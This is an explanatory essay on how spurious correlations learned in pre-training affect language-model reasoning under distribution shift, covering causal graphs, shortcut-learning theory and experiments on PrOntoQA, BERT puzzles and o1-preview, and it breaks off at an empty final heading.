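# Spurious correlations from pre-training, distribution shift and the causal structure of language-model reasoning

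## The argument and the terms it uses

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It acquires most of its abilities in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. That text contains examples of rules of inference being applied, but also many patterns of wording and topic that merely tend to accompany right answers. Researchers disagree about how much a model's apparent reasoning relies on these patterns, and about what happens on problems where the patterns no longer hold.

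Two small deductive problems illustrate the dispute. In each, the task is to decide whether a statement is true or false given three premises. In the first, every cat is a carnivore, no carnivore is herbivorous, and Fae is a cat, so the statement "Fae is not herbivorous" is true. In the second, every mammal is a cat, no cat is warm-blooded, and Fae is a mammal, so "Fae is not warm-blooded" is true. The same two steps lead to both answers, even though both general premises in the second problem are false in the real world. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, built a program called PrOntoQA that generates such problems with their proofs. The first problem is a shortened version of one of theirs, and the second follows their recipe for "false" worlds, which arranges real words at random.

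The two versions share their logical structure, meaning the facts and relations that determine the correct answer, but differ in surface content, meaning the names, events, numbers and phrasing that do not affect the answer. A reasoner who used only the logical structure would do equally well on both. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, Gui and Ji (2025) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on PrOntoQA problems. Answering directly, it got 85% right with familiar content and 67% when the content contradicted common sense. Guessing would give about 50%.

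### Four premises and a conclusion

One explanation of this gap has become common enough to deserve setting out as an explicit argument:

1. Training on next-token prediction fits any association that helps to predict text.
2. Some of these associations do not hold everywhere.
3. Models use them when they reason.
4. Test problems can break them.
5. Therefore accuracy falls on such problems, and the reasoning was statistical rather than causal.

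Premise 2 describes a spurious correlation, an association that helps prediction on the training data but stops holding when circumstances change, because it is not part of what determines the answer. Premise 4 describes a distribution shift, a difference between training and testing in the probabilities of inputs or of input-answer pairs. Problems that follow the training probabilities are in-distribution, and problems that follow different ones are out-of-distribution. In ordinary text, "cat" often appears near "carnivore", and "mammal" near "warm-blooded", so a model could answer the familiar version correctly while ignoring every premise in it. If it relied on the same associations in the absurd version, it would wrongly answer "false".

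The premises support the predicted fall in accuracy better than the claim that the reasoning was statistical *rather than* causal. If models rely heavily enough on these associations, we should expect accuracy to fall. But the second claim also assumes that a model which uses an association when one is available has nothing else to use, and none of the four premises implies this. Premise 1 is compatible with a model learning rules of inference, since these also help predict text. After "every cat is a carnivore" and "Fae is a cat", for example, the rule is an excellent guide to the next sentence. Gui and Ji, who put forward a version of the argument, grant that sufficiently varied data can approximate a randomised experiment, and that a model can then learn causal relations from it along with the biases.

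### A weak and a strong reading

The argument can be read as the weak claim that some model errors arise in this way, or as the strong claim that pre-trained models cannot reason beyond their training distribution at all. In *Causality for Large Language Models*, Wu, Kuang and colleagues (2024) lean towards the strong claim when they repeat the description of language models as "causal parrots", which recite causal statements from their training text without reasoning about them.

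Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) made an earlier and much more exact case for it in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*. They trained BERT, an early language model that is small by present standards, to decide whether a statement follows from a list of facts and if-then rules. The puzzles used a fixed template with adjectives as arbitrary labels, so knowledge of the world could neither help nor hurt. They set the network's weights by hand to show that it had the capacity to solve all of these puzzles. They then generated training puzzles in two ways. One method chooses the facts and rules at random and works out which statements are true. The other randomly chooses which statements are true and then writes facts and rules to fit. Either method can produce any puzzle in the space.

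A network trained on rules-first puzzles solved 95.5% of new rules-first puzzles that required six steps of reasoning, the greatest depth, but 57.3% of six-step puzzles from the other method. Zhang and colleagues argued that the correct procedure is the same for both, so a network that had learned it would not have failed, and this one "has not learned to reason". It had instead picked up statistical features of the puzzles. The simplest is the number of rules, because the more rules a puzzle has, the more likely it is that any given statement can be proved.

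The argument is good, but it doesn't establish the strong reading. The same network solved 99.3% of two-step puzzles from the unfamiliar method, which looks more like a procedure that fails on deeper puzzles than like no procedure. (A network trained the other way round scored 53.0% at two steps.) BERT also had to answer in a single pass, without writing out intermediate steps. And the misleading cues came from the puzzles, not from pre-training, so the experiment supports the general mechanism but isn't direct evidence about the source named in premise 1.

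People also make this kind of mistake. Psychologists call it a content effect, which *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) defines as a tendency to evaluate reasoning problems by their meaning and by prior belief instead of their logical structure. For example, many people accept the argument that all students read, some people who read also write essays, and therefore some students write essays. Far fewer accept it when "write essays" is replaced with "are professors", though both arguments are invalid for the same reason. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave newly written problems to people and to several models. On syllogisms, both people and models were too ready to accept believable conclusions, but all except some of the models still responded to the logic. On a simpler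 task, completing sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas", content had no detectable effect on the accuracy of either group. If a content effect were enough to show that a system does not reason, it would also show that people do not reason.

Recent results also support the weak reading. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, gave models a list of comparisons and asked about a pair of items that the list linked only indirectly. Sometimes the list agreed with the real order, and sometimes it reversed it, as in "trucks are larger than windmills". They tested 110 combinations of a model and a real-world dimension such as population. In 81 of them, direct answers were more accurate for lists that agreed with reality than for reversed lists, as premise 3 predicts. But in 98 of the 110, accuracy on the reversed lists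 rose as the models wrote more reasoning before answering. This rise does not show that accuracy recovered completely, and a defender of the strong reading can reply that arguments of the form "A is larger than B, B is larger than C" are everywhere in the training text, so only the content was new. Still, the models could use the reversed premises rather than only fall back on what they already knew.

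However, writing out the steps does not guarantee valid reasoning. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that reasoned step by step and still judged a syllogism valid when its conclusion, "No birds are cows", was true but did not follow from the premises. The learned association between true conclusions and valid arguments had carried over into the written reasoning.

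### Stages of training

Premise 1 is about pre-training, but most models in ordinary use have also had further training. Wu and colleagues describe the stages that were standard in 2024. In pre-training, which needs no labelled data, training on text such as "Cats are carnivores" adjusts the model's weights so that "carnivores" becomes a more likely continuation of "Cats are". Supervised fine-tuning uses examples paired with the desired response, such as the problem about Fae with a correct solution. Preference training, best known in the form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses people's judgements of a model's responses. If raters prefer an explanation of why Fae is not herbivorous to a bare "true", the model learns to write explanations.

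Two further methods matter for later models. In distillation, a stronger model writes out the reasoning about Fae and a weaker one learns to imitate it. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts the problem many times, and an automatic check rewards the attempts whose final answer is "true". The reward depends only on the final answer, so an attempt that reaches "true" through a bad step gets the same reward as a sound one.

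The reasoning steps that a model writes before its answer are its chain of thought (CoT). For the familiar problem, a chain of thought might be "Fae is a cat, so Fae is a carnivore, so Fae is not herbivorous." Researchers first got models to write such steps by asking for them or by putting worked examples in the prompt. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) recounts how this practice led developers to build reasoning models, which they train further, with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. Any of these later training stages might weaken an association from pre-training, leave it unchanged or add new ones, so evidence about one kind of model does not automatically apply to another.

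### Causal terms

The word "causal" in the conclusion comes from statistical theory. A structural causal model (SCM) consists of a set of variables, a graph showing which variables cause which, and a rule for how each variable depends on its causes. One practice problem that Gui and Ji use involves a husband, a wife and an alarm clock. Whether the husband sets the alarm affects what the wife does and whether the clock rings, and what the wife does also affects whether it rings. The rules are probabilities, such as a 42% chance that the alarm rings if the husband does not set it and a 51% chance if he does.

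An intervention, written do(X), sets a variable to a chosen value from outside. Here it would mean making the husband set the alarm, whatever he would otherwise have done, and seeing how often it rings. Nothing in this graph influences the husband, so the effect is nine percentage points whether he is made to set the alarm or merely observed to have set it. In general, intervening and observing can give different results.

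Two variables can vary together without either affecting the other if they share a common cause, called a confounder. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example by a metal token visible on the scan, and pneumonia was more common in some hospitals than in others. The hospital is the confounder because it accounts for both the token and the rate of disease. Adding the token to another patient's scan, which is an intervention on the token, might well change the network's prediction, but it would not change whether the patient has pneumonia.

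A collider is a common effect of two causes, the reverse of a confounder. Selecting cases by a collider can create an association between causes that had none. Suppose that in a large pool of exercises, believable and unbelievable conclusions are equally often valid. To avoid confusing pupils, a textbook editor drops every exercise in which logic and common sense disagree. Inclusion in the textbook now depends on both believability and validity, and within the textbook a believable conclusion is always valid. A model trained on that book could answer all its exercises correctly by judging believability alone. Gui and Ji apply similar reasoning to language models. They treat the prompt as a collider of surface content and logical structure, which become associated through selection in the training data, and the bias that the trained model inherits as a hidden confounder.

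### Origins

The ideas in this argument are older than the language models it concerns. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, observed that a causal model generally predicts as well after an intervention as before it, while a non-causal one can predict very badly. They used this to find causes by looking for models whose accuracy stays the same across different settings. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, applied the idea to neural networks. Their main example is a network that learns to tell cows from camels by the landscape, because most of the cows in its training pictures stand on green pasture, and then fails on cows at the beach. Minimising training error, they wrote, leads machines into "recklessly absorbing all the correlations found in training data", which is essentially premise 1. A year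 later, Geirhos and colleagues collected many such failures under the name of shortcut learning. In one case, a language model seemed to reason, but its accuracy fell to chance once researchers removed the superficial cues from the test.

The remedy has had more mixed results than the diagnosis. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) acknowledged evidence that ordinary training was still the best method on many out-of-distribution problems. Researchers still pursue the approach, and *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) applies it to shortcuts in text classification. Around 2022, researchers began applying the diagnosis to reasoning in language models. The papers by Zhang and colleagues, Saparov and He, and Lampinen and colleagues all appeared that year.

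The present debate brings together two lines of work, one on training data and the other on the reasoning process. In the first, Gui and Ji replace the events in a problem with randomly chosen letters before fine-tuning, so that surface content cannot predict the answer, and then measure accuracy on unfamiliar content. In the second, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, intervene on the instruction or the written steps and observe whether the answer changes. Their ideal is a causal chain in which the instruction affects the steps and only the steps affect the answer.

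Both lines of work use the term "spurious correlations", but in slightly different senses. Gui and Ji mean a correlation between surface content and the answer, while Bao and colleagues mean a link from the instruction to the answer that bypasses the written steps. A model can have either fault without the other. For example, if a model wrote "mammals are warm-blooded" in its chain of thought about Fae and drew its answer from that line, it would satisfy the causal chain and still get the problem wrong.

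## What makes a learned correlation spurious

The range of the tides rises and falls with the brightness of the night sky because the phase of the moon drives both. Statisticians would call this correlation spurious, since neither quantity causes the other. But it is stable, unlike the associations that cause trouble in reasoning. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) points out that a model that predicted tides from moonlight might do reasonably well.

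For language models, the useful definition of a spurious correlation is based on instability across a chosen range of circumstances in which people might use the model. An association that helps in training is spurious over that range if the probability of the answer given the feature changes within it because the feature does not help determine the answer. The causal condition is needed because real causes can also become worse predictors, for example when another cause starts to matter more. Whether an association is spurious also depends on the range chosen. For example, moonlight is a good guide to the tides on any natural night, but a bad one if the range includes a floodlit harbour.

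Researchers use the term more loosely than this. In a first round of 65 machine-learning papers, Bell and Wang found very few that relied on a causal definition. Researchers instead objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, failed on new data, was not what a person would use, or caused social harm. The second objection is the closest to instability. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, formally defines a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the correct label. This can't be literally true of the training data, where the problem is that the attribute does predict the label. The definition makes sense only if the attribute fails to predict the label in other data, so it also depends on instability.

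### Noise, memorised answers and background knowledge

Noise and memorisation of test items are separate faults that can look like a spurious correlation. In a small sample, the phase of the moon might happen to track air pollution, but a second sample from the same place would not show the pattern. A model that was trained on a problem and its answer can repeat the answer without having learned anything general. Changing the names in the problem may then make it answer incorrectly, much as if it had been relying on the names.

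New problems generated by the same process as the training problems help to distinguish a spurious correlation from a chance pattern or a memorised answer, because only the spurious correlation still helps the model solve them. It keeps helping until the process changes, so an ordinary in-distribution test will not expose it.

Background knowledge is harder to classify. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is true and useful, and it describes a causal relation. But a puzzle could be set in a town where, by stipulation, smoking protects people from lung cancer and has no other effect on their risk of it. Giving up smoking would not lower a resident's risk there, so a model that answers from its knowledge of the real world will be wrong. Gui and Ji mention a related case, in which domain knowledge about lung cancer biases a model's output about whether someone keeps smoking.

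Smoking causes cancer in the real world, but the puzzle's stipulated premises alone determine its answer. The association between the words "smoking" and "cancer" and the answer "yes" is therefore stable across ordinary medical questions, but spurious across a range that includes puzzles with contrary premises. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) accept this kind of relativity, writing that whether a dependence counts as spurious is a "problem-specific judgement" for each analyst.

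Removing the model's knowledge about smoking would be a poor remedy, because most questions about smoking leave the relevant facts for the reader to supply. The model should use what it knows when the prompt leaves the matter open and set that knowledge aside when the prompt settles it. An error on the puzzle is evidence that the model misapplied a fact it was right to learn.

### Where the associations come from

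Veitch and colleagues trace such associations to confounding and selection, the mechanisms behind the pneumonia scans and the edited textbook. Their examples from online reviews show why these associations are unstable. If people who buy books write more cheerful reviews and are also more likely to mark reviews as helpful, cheerful wording will predict "helpful" votes even if it doesn't cause them. This association will weaken or strengthen if books are rare in the training data and common later.

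Selection can create a spurious correlation. Suppose a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and most romantic comedies reach that number but only excellent horror films do. A model that has learned from this dataset to predict a film's score from its genre will overrate ordinary horror films when someone applies it to all films.

Real correlations are often only partly spurious. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review that is more helpful, so sentiment affects votes as well as being accidentally associated with them. Veitch and colleagues call a correlation "purely spurious" only when there is no such effect. They require that, once the sentiment and the part of the text it does not influence are known, the rest of the text provides no further information about the votes.

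Confounding and selection both make some pairings of feature and answer more common than others in the training data. The compiler of a dataset can also create this imbalance directly, by collecting many photographs of land birds on land and few of land birds on water. A difference in how often the features themselves appear does not create a correlation. If cats appear in ten times as many puzzles as ferrets, but half the puzzles about each animal have the answer "true", the animal does not help predict the answer.

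How unequal the pairings must be depends on how easy the feature is to learn. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a condition for image classifiers. Let α be the share of training examples that fit the shortcut, and let βs and βc be the strengths of the shortcut and of the correct feature. Training favours the shortcut at first if

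βs × (2α − 1) > βc.

When α is 0.5, the left side is zero, and the shortcut gets no head start however strong it is. The shortcut must be more than twice as strong as the correct feature when α is 0.75, but only about 1.1 times as strong when α is 0.95. If the condition holds, the network does worse than chance on the exceptions for a period early in training. The theorem covers only that period and uses a linear approximation of the network, so it explains the head start but not the final result.

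### Gui and Ji's graph

Gui and Ji apply the idea of selection to reasoning problems. Their graph is E → X ← S → Y. The event content E (cats, alarm clocks, smoking) and the logical structure S produce the prompt X, while S alone produces the answer Y. They ask what a model learns when it is trained to predict Y from X.

Their derivation starts by averaging over every content e and structure s that could lie behind the prompt:

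P(Y | X) = Σₑ Σₛ P(Y | s, e, X) P(e, s | X).

Given the structure, neither the content nor the prompt adds any information about the answer, so the first factor reduces to P(Y | s). Splitting the second factor in two gives their equation 2:

P(Y | X) = Σₑ Σₛ P(Y | s) P(s | X) P(e | X, s).

The selection of training data makes content and structure dependent on each other given the prompt. Gui and Ji argue that the last term, P(e | X, s), therefore makes the prediction depend spuriously on content.

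The algebra does not support this. The content e appears in no other factor, and for any fixed structure the probabilities of all the possible contents must add up to 1, however strongly content and structure depend on each other. Summing over e therefore removes the term:

P(Y | X) = Σₛ P(Y | s) P(s | X).

Gui and Ji reach the same shorter formula, their equation 5, only after assigning random letters to the events, but it also holds without the letters.

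Their diagnosis can still be right, but only if the problem is in P(s | X), the inference from the prompt to its structure. Suppose most training prompts about familiar animals happen to have structures that make the believable conclusion true. Familiar wording is then evidence about structure, and a predictor that is unsure of the structure predicts better by using it. Random letters help because they remove this evidence. But if the prompt fully reveals the structure, P(s | X) is 1 for the actual structure and 0 for every other, and an ideal predictor ignores the content no matter how strong the correlation was in training.

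The puzzles about Fae are of this kind, since the text contains every premise needed. A predictor with unlimited ability to work out what follows from those premises would not need cues from the wording, but a real model has limited ability and must rely on its imperfect reading of the prompt.

Two other steps in the derivation need care. Gui and Ji let Y include the written reasoning as well as the final answer, and a line such as "Fae is a carnivore" depends on the content. The assumption that S alone produces Y is therefore safe for "true" or "false", but it holds for the reasoning only when symbols replace the events. They also represent the bias of a trained model as a hidden confounder U, which gives content a second route to the answer. This is an assumption about the trained model and does not follow from the equation for the data. U is also not a confounder in the usual sense, because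 a confounder has to vary from case to case and a trained model's weights are the same for every prompt. U is better read as shorthand for a learned function that responds to wording.

### When following the wording is the best policy

A shortcut can be worth using when a model sometimes misreads a problem's structure. Suppose every problem has a yes-or-no answer, and the wording suggests the right one in 90% of training problems. The model can also use the problem's structure, which it reads correctly 80% of the time, and a misreading gives the wrong answer. Assume misreadings are equally common whether the wording helps or misleads. The training problems then divide as follows.

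| | Structure read correctly | Structure misread |
|---|---|---|
| Wording suggests the right answer | 72% | 18% |
| Wording suggests the wrong answer | 8% | 2% |

In 74% of problems, the wording and the reading of the structure give the same answer, so it makes no difference which the model follows. When they conflict, as they do in the other 26%, the wording is right with probability 0.18/0.26, or about 69%. The best policy for the training data is therefore to always follow the wording, which scores 90%. If the association reverses, so that the wording is right in only 10% of problems, the same policy scores 10%. Following the structure alone scores 80% in both settings.

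The model identifies the structure correctly four times in five, but its answers do not reflect this because answers that ignored the structure were more accurate in training. The 10% alone therefore does not show that the model cannot reason about these problems.

The result also depends sharply on how reliably the model reads the structure. If it reads the structure correctly with probability r, only the wording gives the right answer in 0.9 × (1 − r) of all problems, and only the structure does in 0.1 × r. These shares are equal when r is 0.9. Above that, the best policy is to follow the structure, even though the wording is still right in 90% of the training data. Improving reading accuracy from 89% to 91% would therefore raise accuracy on reversed problems from 10% to 91%.

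Real models are unlikely to change so abruptly, because some problems are easier to read than others. Suppose the model reads half the problems with 99% reliability and half with 61%, still averaging 80%, and can distinguish the two halves. The best policy now uses structure on the easy half and wording on the hard half. It scores 94.5% in training and 54.5% after a reversal, with nearly all of the new errors on the hard problems. The network that Zhang and colleagues trained showed a similar pattern. It handled unfamiliar two-step puzzles but failed on six-step ones.

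In the example above, a model that ignores the wording is more stable but ten points less accurate in training, so ordinary training does not favor it. Veitch and colleagues call such a model counterfactually invariant, meaning that its output would stay the same if someone changed only the feature that shouldn't matter. They prove, under certain assumptions about the causal graph, that the invariant predictor with the lowest training error also has the lowest error of any invariant predictor after the spurious association shifts. The proof does not compare invariant predictors with those that use the spurious feature.

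### Why training can prefer a shortcut to a perfect rule

In the cases so far, networks learned the shortcut because the structure was hard to detect. They also learn shortcuts when another feature perfectly predicts the answer, which needs a different explanation. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found an explanation in the training procedure, which they describe in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*.

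In their simplest case, each example is a list of 300 numbers, and the answer is +1 or −1. The second number is the answer. The first is a shortcut, ten times as large, whose sign matches the answer in 90% of training examples but only 10% of test examples. The rest are random noise. They trained a linear model, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers, on 1,000 examples. They used gradient descent on cross-entropy, the standard loss, which is high when the model assigns the right answer a low probability. The model got every training example right but fewer than 40% of the test examples, and its test accuracy was still no better than chance after 50,000 passes through the training data.

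Margins explain why the model relies on the shortcut. An example's margin is how far the model's score falls on the correct side of zero. Cross-entropy keeps falling as margins grow but never reaches zero, so once a linear model classifies every training example correctly, further training pushes it towards the "max-margin" solution, which has the smallest weights that still give every example a margin of at least 1. Keeping weights small favours the shortcut. Its values are ten times as large as those of the true answer, so a weight of 0.1 on the shortcut moves the score as far as a weight of 1 on the true answer. The shortcut gets the exceptions wrong, but there are few of them, and the model can fit each one using accidental patterns in that example's noise. Those patterns don't help on new data, and the model was right on only about 30% of test examples that broke the shortcut, against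 about 90% of those that followed it.

The general theorem assumes a linear model, exceptions that make up less than a tenth of the data, enough noise dimensions relative to the number of exceptions, and a sufficiently magnified shortcut. It does not require the model to have more parameters than examples, a condition researchers had often blamed for shortcut learning. Puli and colleagues also tried loss functions that discourage large margins. Depending on the loss, accuracy on the worst-affected group rose from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5% on a benchmark of bird photographs, and from 60.1% to between 67.8% and 69.9% on a benchmark of online comments. Margins are evidently part of the explanation, though considerable error remains.

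This argument does not carry over straightforwardly to the pre-training of large language models. Most passages of text have many reasonable continuations, so the model never reaches the point where it predicts everything correctly and only the margins are left to improve. The argument fits fine-tuning better, where a model may train many times on a small set of problems with definite answers. Even there it is an analogy, since the theorem is about linear models.

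LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a related result for a nonlinear network. The correct answer depends on whether two inputs differ, a rule called exclusive or (XOR), so neither input is useful alone. A third input is a simple shortcut that nearly always matches the answer. The network's reliance on the shortcut grows exponentially fast. Once the network is confident about the examples that fit the shortcut, those examples contribute almost nothing to further learning, and the part of the training signal that would teach it XOR becomes exponentially weak. After as much training as the network would have needed to learn XOR without the shortcut, its accuracy is close to 100% on examples that fit the shortcut and close to 0% on the exceptions.

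The proof relies on the extreme assumption that the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. It also covers only a two-layer network, inputs that are all +1 or −1, and a single shortcut competing with a single rule. LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations suggest that the network can eventually learn XOR if the share of exceptions is fixed. For an idealised single neuron, they derive the rate at which the correct rule grows, 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the share of exceptions. This rate is about 0.40 when 10% of examples are exceptions and 0.09 when 1% are, so the rule takes more than four times as long to catch up when exceptions make up 1%.

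In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained small networks on unlimited fresh examples. Even when a shortcut agreed with the answer 99% of the time, the networks eventually learned the correct rule perfectly. Simpler shortcuts delayed this for longer, and when data were limited, the delay lowered final accuracy. The networks also kept the shortcut after learning the rule, with the two mostly in separate groups of neurons.

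This is probably a better guide to pre-training than the extreme case. A very large corpus contains many exceptions to a shortcut even when they are a small share of the text, so many shortcuts should delay the learning of a rule without preventing it permanently. But no proof of this kind covers a full-size language model, in which many cues and rules compete at once, and a finite training run may end before the model learns a slow rule.

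### Shortcuts within the logic

Zhang and colleagues' puzzles are closer to reasoning in language, and they contain a kind of shortcut that Gui and Ji's graph leaves out. The number of rules in a puzzle predicts the answer, because adding a rule can never make a provable statement unprovable. Among puzzles generated rules-first, 49.9% of statements were provable with 38 rules, and 92.7% with 80. Rule count is not surface content, so replacing every adjective with a random letter would not affect this association. Its direction is much the same under every method of generating puzzles, but its strength varies, which makes it unreliable.

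To test whether the network used this cue, Zhang and colleagues rebalanced the training puzzles so that, for any number of rules up to 80, half the statements were provable. The network trained on the original puzzles scored 88.3% on balanced puzzles that required six steps, down from 95.5% on the originals. On six-step puzzles from the unfamiliar method, a network trained on the balanced puzzles scored 68.1%, compared with 57.3% for the original network. So reliance on the number of rules accounts for part of the failure, but clearly not all of it.

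Removing every such cue soon becomes impractical. Of the puzzles with 15 facts, 90.8% had a provable statement. Balancing them without ending up with fewer puzzles means generating at least 5.5 times as many and discarding most of the provable ones. If the average length of the rules is also fixed, the provable share rises to 97.5% and 20 times as many puzzles are needed. If the number of rules is fixed too, the figures are 99.1% and 55.6 times. Zhang and colleagues infer that the cues may be countless and that no one could remove them all.

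That inference is plausible, but it shows only that training data will always contain shortcuts, not that every learner will rely on them. Zhang and colleagues say that their conclusion extends naturally to other models with the same basic architecture, but their evidence comes from BERT, and their hand-built solution uses one layer of the network for each step of reasoning. A model that writes out its steps does not need a layer for each one, and if writing them helps it read the structure more reliably, the shortcut offers less advantage.

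### Variety in place of randomisation

A randomised medical trial avoids confounding because chance decides who gets the drug. Training text could have a similar effect if it paired every kind of content with every kind of structure equally often. Content would then be no evidence of structure, and a model could learn the rule from prediction alone. Gui and Ji concede for this reason that a model can learn causation from sufficiently random data, and this is the main argument against treating premise 1 as a reason for pessimism.

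Partial variety can be enough. Suppose the earlier model, which reads structure correctly 80% of the time, also trains on problems from sources where the wording points to the right answer only half the time. Once these make up more than a quarter of the training problems, the wording is right in fewer than 80% of problems overall, and the model does best by following the structure.

This works only if the model cannot distinguish the sources. If textbook exercises have a recognisable format, the best policy is to follow the wording in those exercises and the structure elsewhere, and the model will still fail on a reversed problem that looks like a textbook exercise. The same sensitivity to context is useful in the smoking puzzle, where the model should treat "suppose that" as a sign to ignore its prior knowledge. Whether this sensitivity helps or harms depends on how reliably the context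 indicates the right policy.

More text is not necessarily more varied. A model trained on ten times as many problems with the same 90% association would only learn the association more precisely. Gui and Ji cite a theoretical result that no method can guarantee success on out-of-distribution problems without some information beyond the training data, because nothing in the data marks which features are causal. If two features always occur together, it is impossible to tell from the data which one determines the answer.

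Zhang and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of puzzles from both their methods, and it scored 95.6% on new six-step puzzles from the mixture. When they altered one of the methods slightly, so that provable statements tended to have more alternative proofs, accuracy at six steps fell to 55.2%. This doesn't refute the hopeful view, because two methods provide very little variety compared with the text of the internet. But it suggests that variety has to extend to the particular cues a model might use, including ones that nobody has thought to vary.

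## Signs of pre-training statistics in a model's reasoning

The argument contains two claims about existing models: they use spurious correlations when they reason, and they acquired these correlations in pre-training. A model's failure on altered problems supports the first claim, but the model could have learned the same association from fine-tuning data or even from examples in a prompt. To locate the source, researchers have to change the training text and see whether the errors change too.

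### Familiar, nonsense and contrary content

Gui and Ji tested existing models on three versions of the PrOntoQA problems: familiar ones, ones that contradict common sense, and ones that replace the real words with random strings such as "xvua". Pre-training can't have taught a model whether an xvua is warm-blooded, so the random-string problems provide a baseline for measuring how much real-world knowledge helps or hurts. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

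| | Familiar | Nonsense words | Contrary to common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct answer | 85.0 | 78.25 | 67.0 |
| GPT-4o, chain of thought | 86.5 | 80.5 | 80.25 |
| GPT-4o, chain of thought and solved examples | 86.5 | 80.0 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, direct answer | 83.5 | 78.0 | 61.25 |
| GPT-4o-mini, chain of thought | 87.0 | 80.05 | 74.0 |

When GPT-4o answered directly, its accuracy was about 7 points higher with familiar content than with nonsense words, and about 11 points lower than with nonsense words when the premises contradicted knowledge of the world. We would expect this pattern if the model used that knowledge as a cue.

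With a chain of thought, GPT-4o did as well on contrary content as on nonsense words. The simplest explanation is that false premises no longer misled it, but they may still have done so, with the harm offset by real words being easier to keep track of than random strings. It still scored about 6 points higher on familiar content. Most of the scores are multiples of a quarter point, which suggests 400 problems per version, in which case 6 points is only a little over two standard errors. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, still scored 13 points higher on familiar content than on contrary content.

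Adding solved examples to the prompt widened GPT-4o's gap again, from about 6 points to 13. Gui and Ji suggest that such examples can introduce spurious correlations of their own. If so, part of the 13-point gap came from the prompt rather than from pre-training.

They found no such gap on CLadder, a benchmark of causal questions like the one about the alarm clock. GPT-4o's direct answers were right 55.6% of the time on familiar content and 55.7% on contrary content, but this is weak evidence because guessing would score about 50%, so there was little accuracy to lose. With a chain of thought, GPT-4o scored 70.0% on familiar content and 71.2% on contrary content, which is more informative. CLadder questions usually supply probabilities and call for a calculation, so common sense may be a poor guide to the answer.

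None of this shows when GPT-4o learned to use familiar content as a cue. OpenAI trained it in several stages and has not published the data. Gui and Ji compared versions of a problem without comparing training sets, so they could only infer that pre-training was the cause.

Newer open models show the same pattern. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* reports tests on syllogisms with true or false conclusions. Answering directly, Qwen2.5-32B recognised every valid argument with a true conclusion but only 61% of those with a false one. The paper measures the content effect by averaging two differences in accuracy:

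½ [(valid, true − valid, false) + (invalid, false − invalid, true)].

A score of 0 means that the truth of the conclusion had no overall effect on accuracy, and 1 means that it determined every answer. Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.348 when answering directly and 0.096 with a chain of thought. For Qwen3-14B, a newer reasoning model, the score fell from 0.213 to 0.014. Small models may remain more susceptible. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports a high content effect in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3, but warns that the test may not reliably separate such effects from noise.

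### Errors that follow frequency

If models' habits come from the statistics of text, those statistics should also affect performance on tasks that don't depend on beliefs about the world. In 2022, Razeghi and colleagues reported that models were more accurate on problems whose terms appeared more often in the training data. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) derived three predictions from models' training to predict the next word of internet text. Models should do worse on rare tasks than on equally complex common ones. They should do better when the correct answer is a likely sequence of words, even if the task has only one correct answer. The probability of the input should also affect accuracy, but less than the probability of the answer does.

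McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some earlier tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. One task was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The procedure is the same for every message, but accuracy ranged from 47% when the message was an improbable string of words to 92% when it was a probable one.

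The frequency of the task mattered less for o1-preview than for earlier models. It was almost perfect at forming acronyms from the first letters of words, which is a common task, and from the second letters, which is a rare one. But it used far more reasoning tokens on the rare version, and differences in accuracy reappeared on harder problems. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", the model sorted the list more accurately into alphabetical order than into reverse order.

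The model also decoded less probable messages better with a shift of 13, which is common online, than with a shift of 12. How common the shift is may not fully explain this difference. The alphabet has 26 letters, so a model that shifts by 13 in the wrong direction still gets the right answer.

A model may have learned the cipher and still prefer probable answers. Most messages are ordinary sentences, so a decoder that sometimes makes mistakes will be right more often if it corrects its output towards ordinary sentences. For the same reason, wording was the best guide for the hypothetical model that misread one problem in five.

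These results are better evidence about the source than the swapped content is, because the predictions came from the training objective and the make-up of internet text. They are still correlational, since something other than frequency could make the rare tasks harder. o1-preview dates from September 2024, so the size of its errors is a poor guide to the size of errors in the much stronger reasoning models released since.

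### Changing the training text

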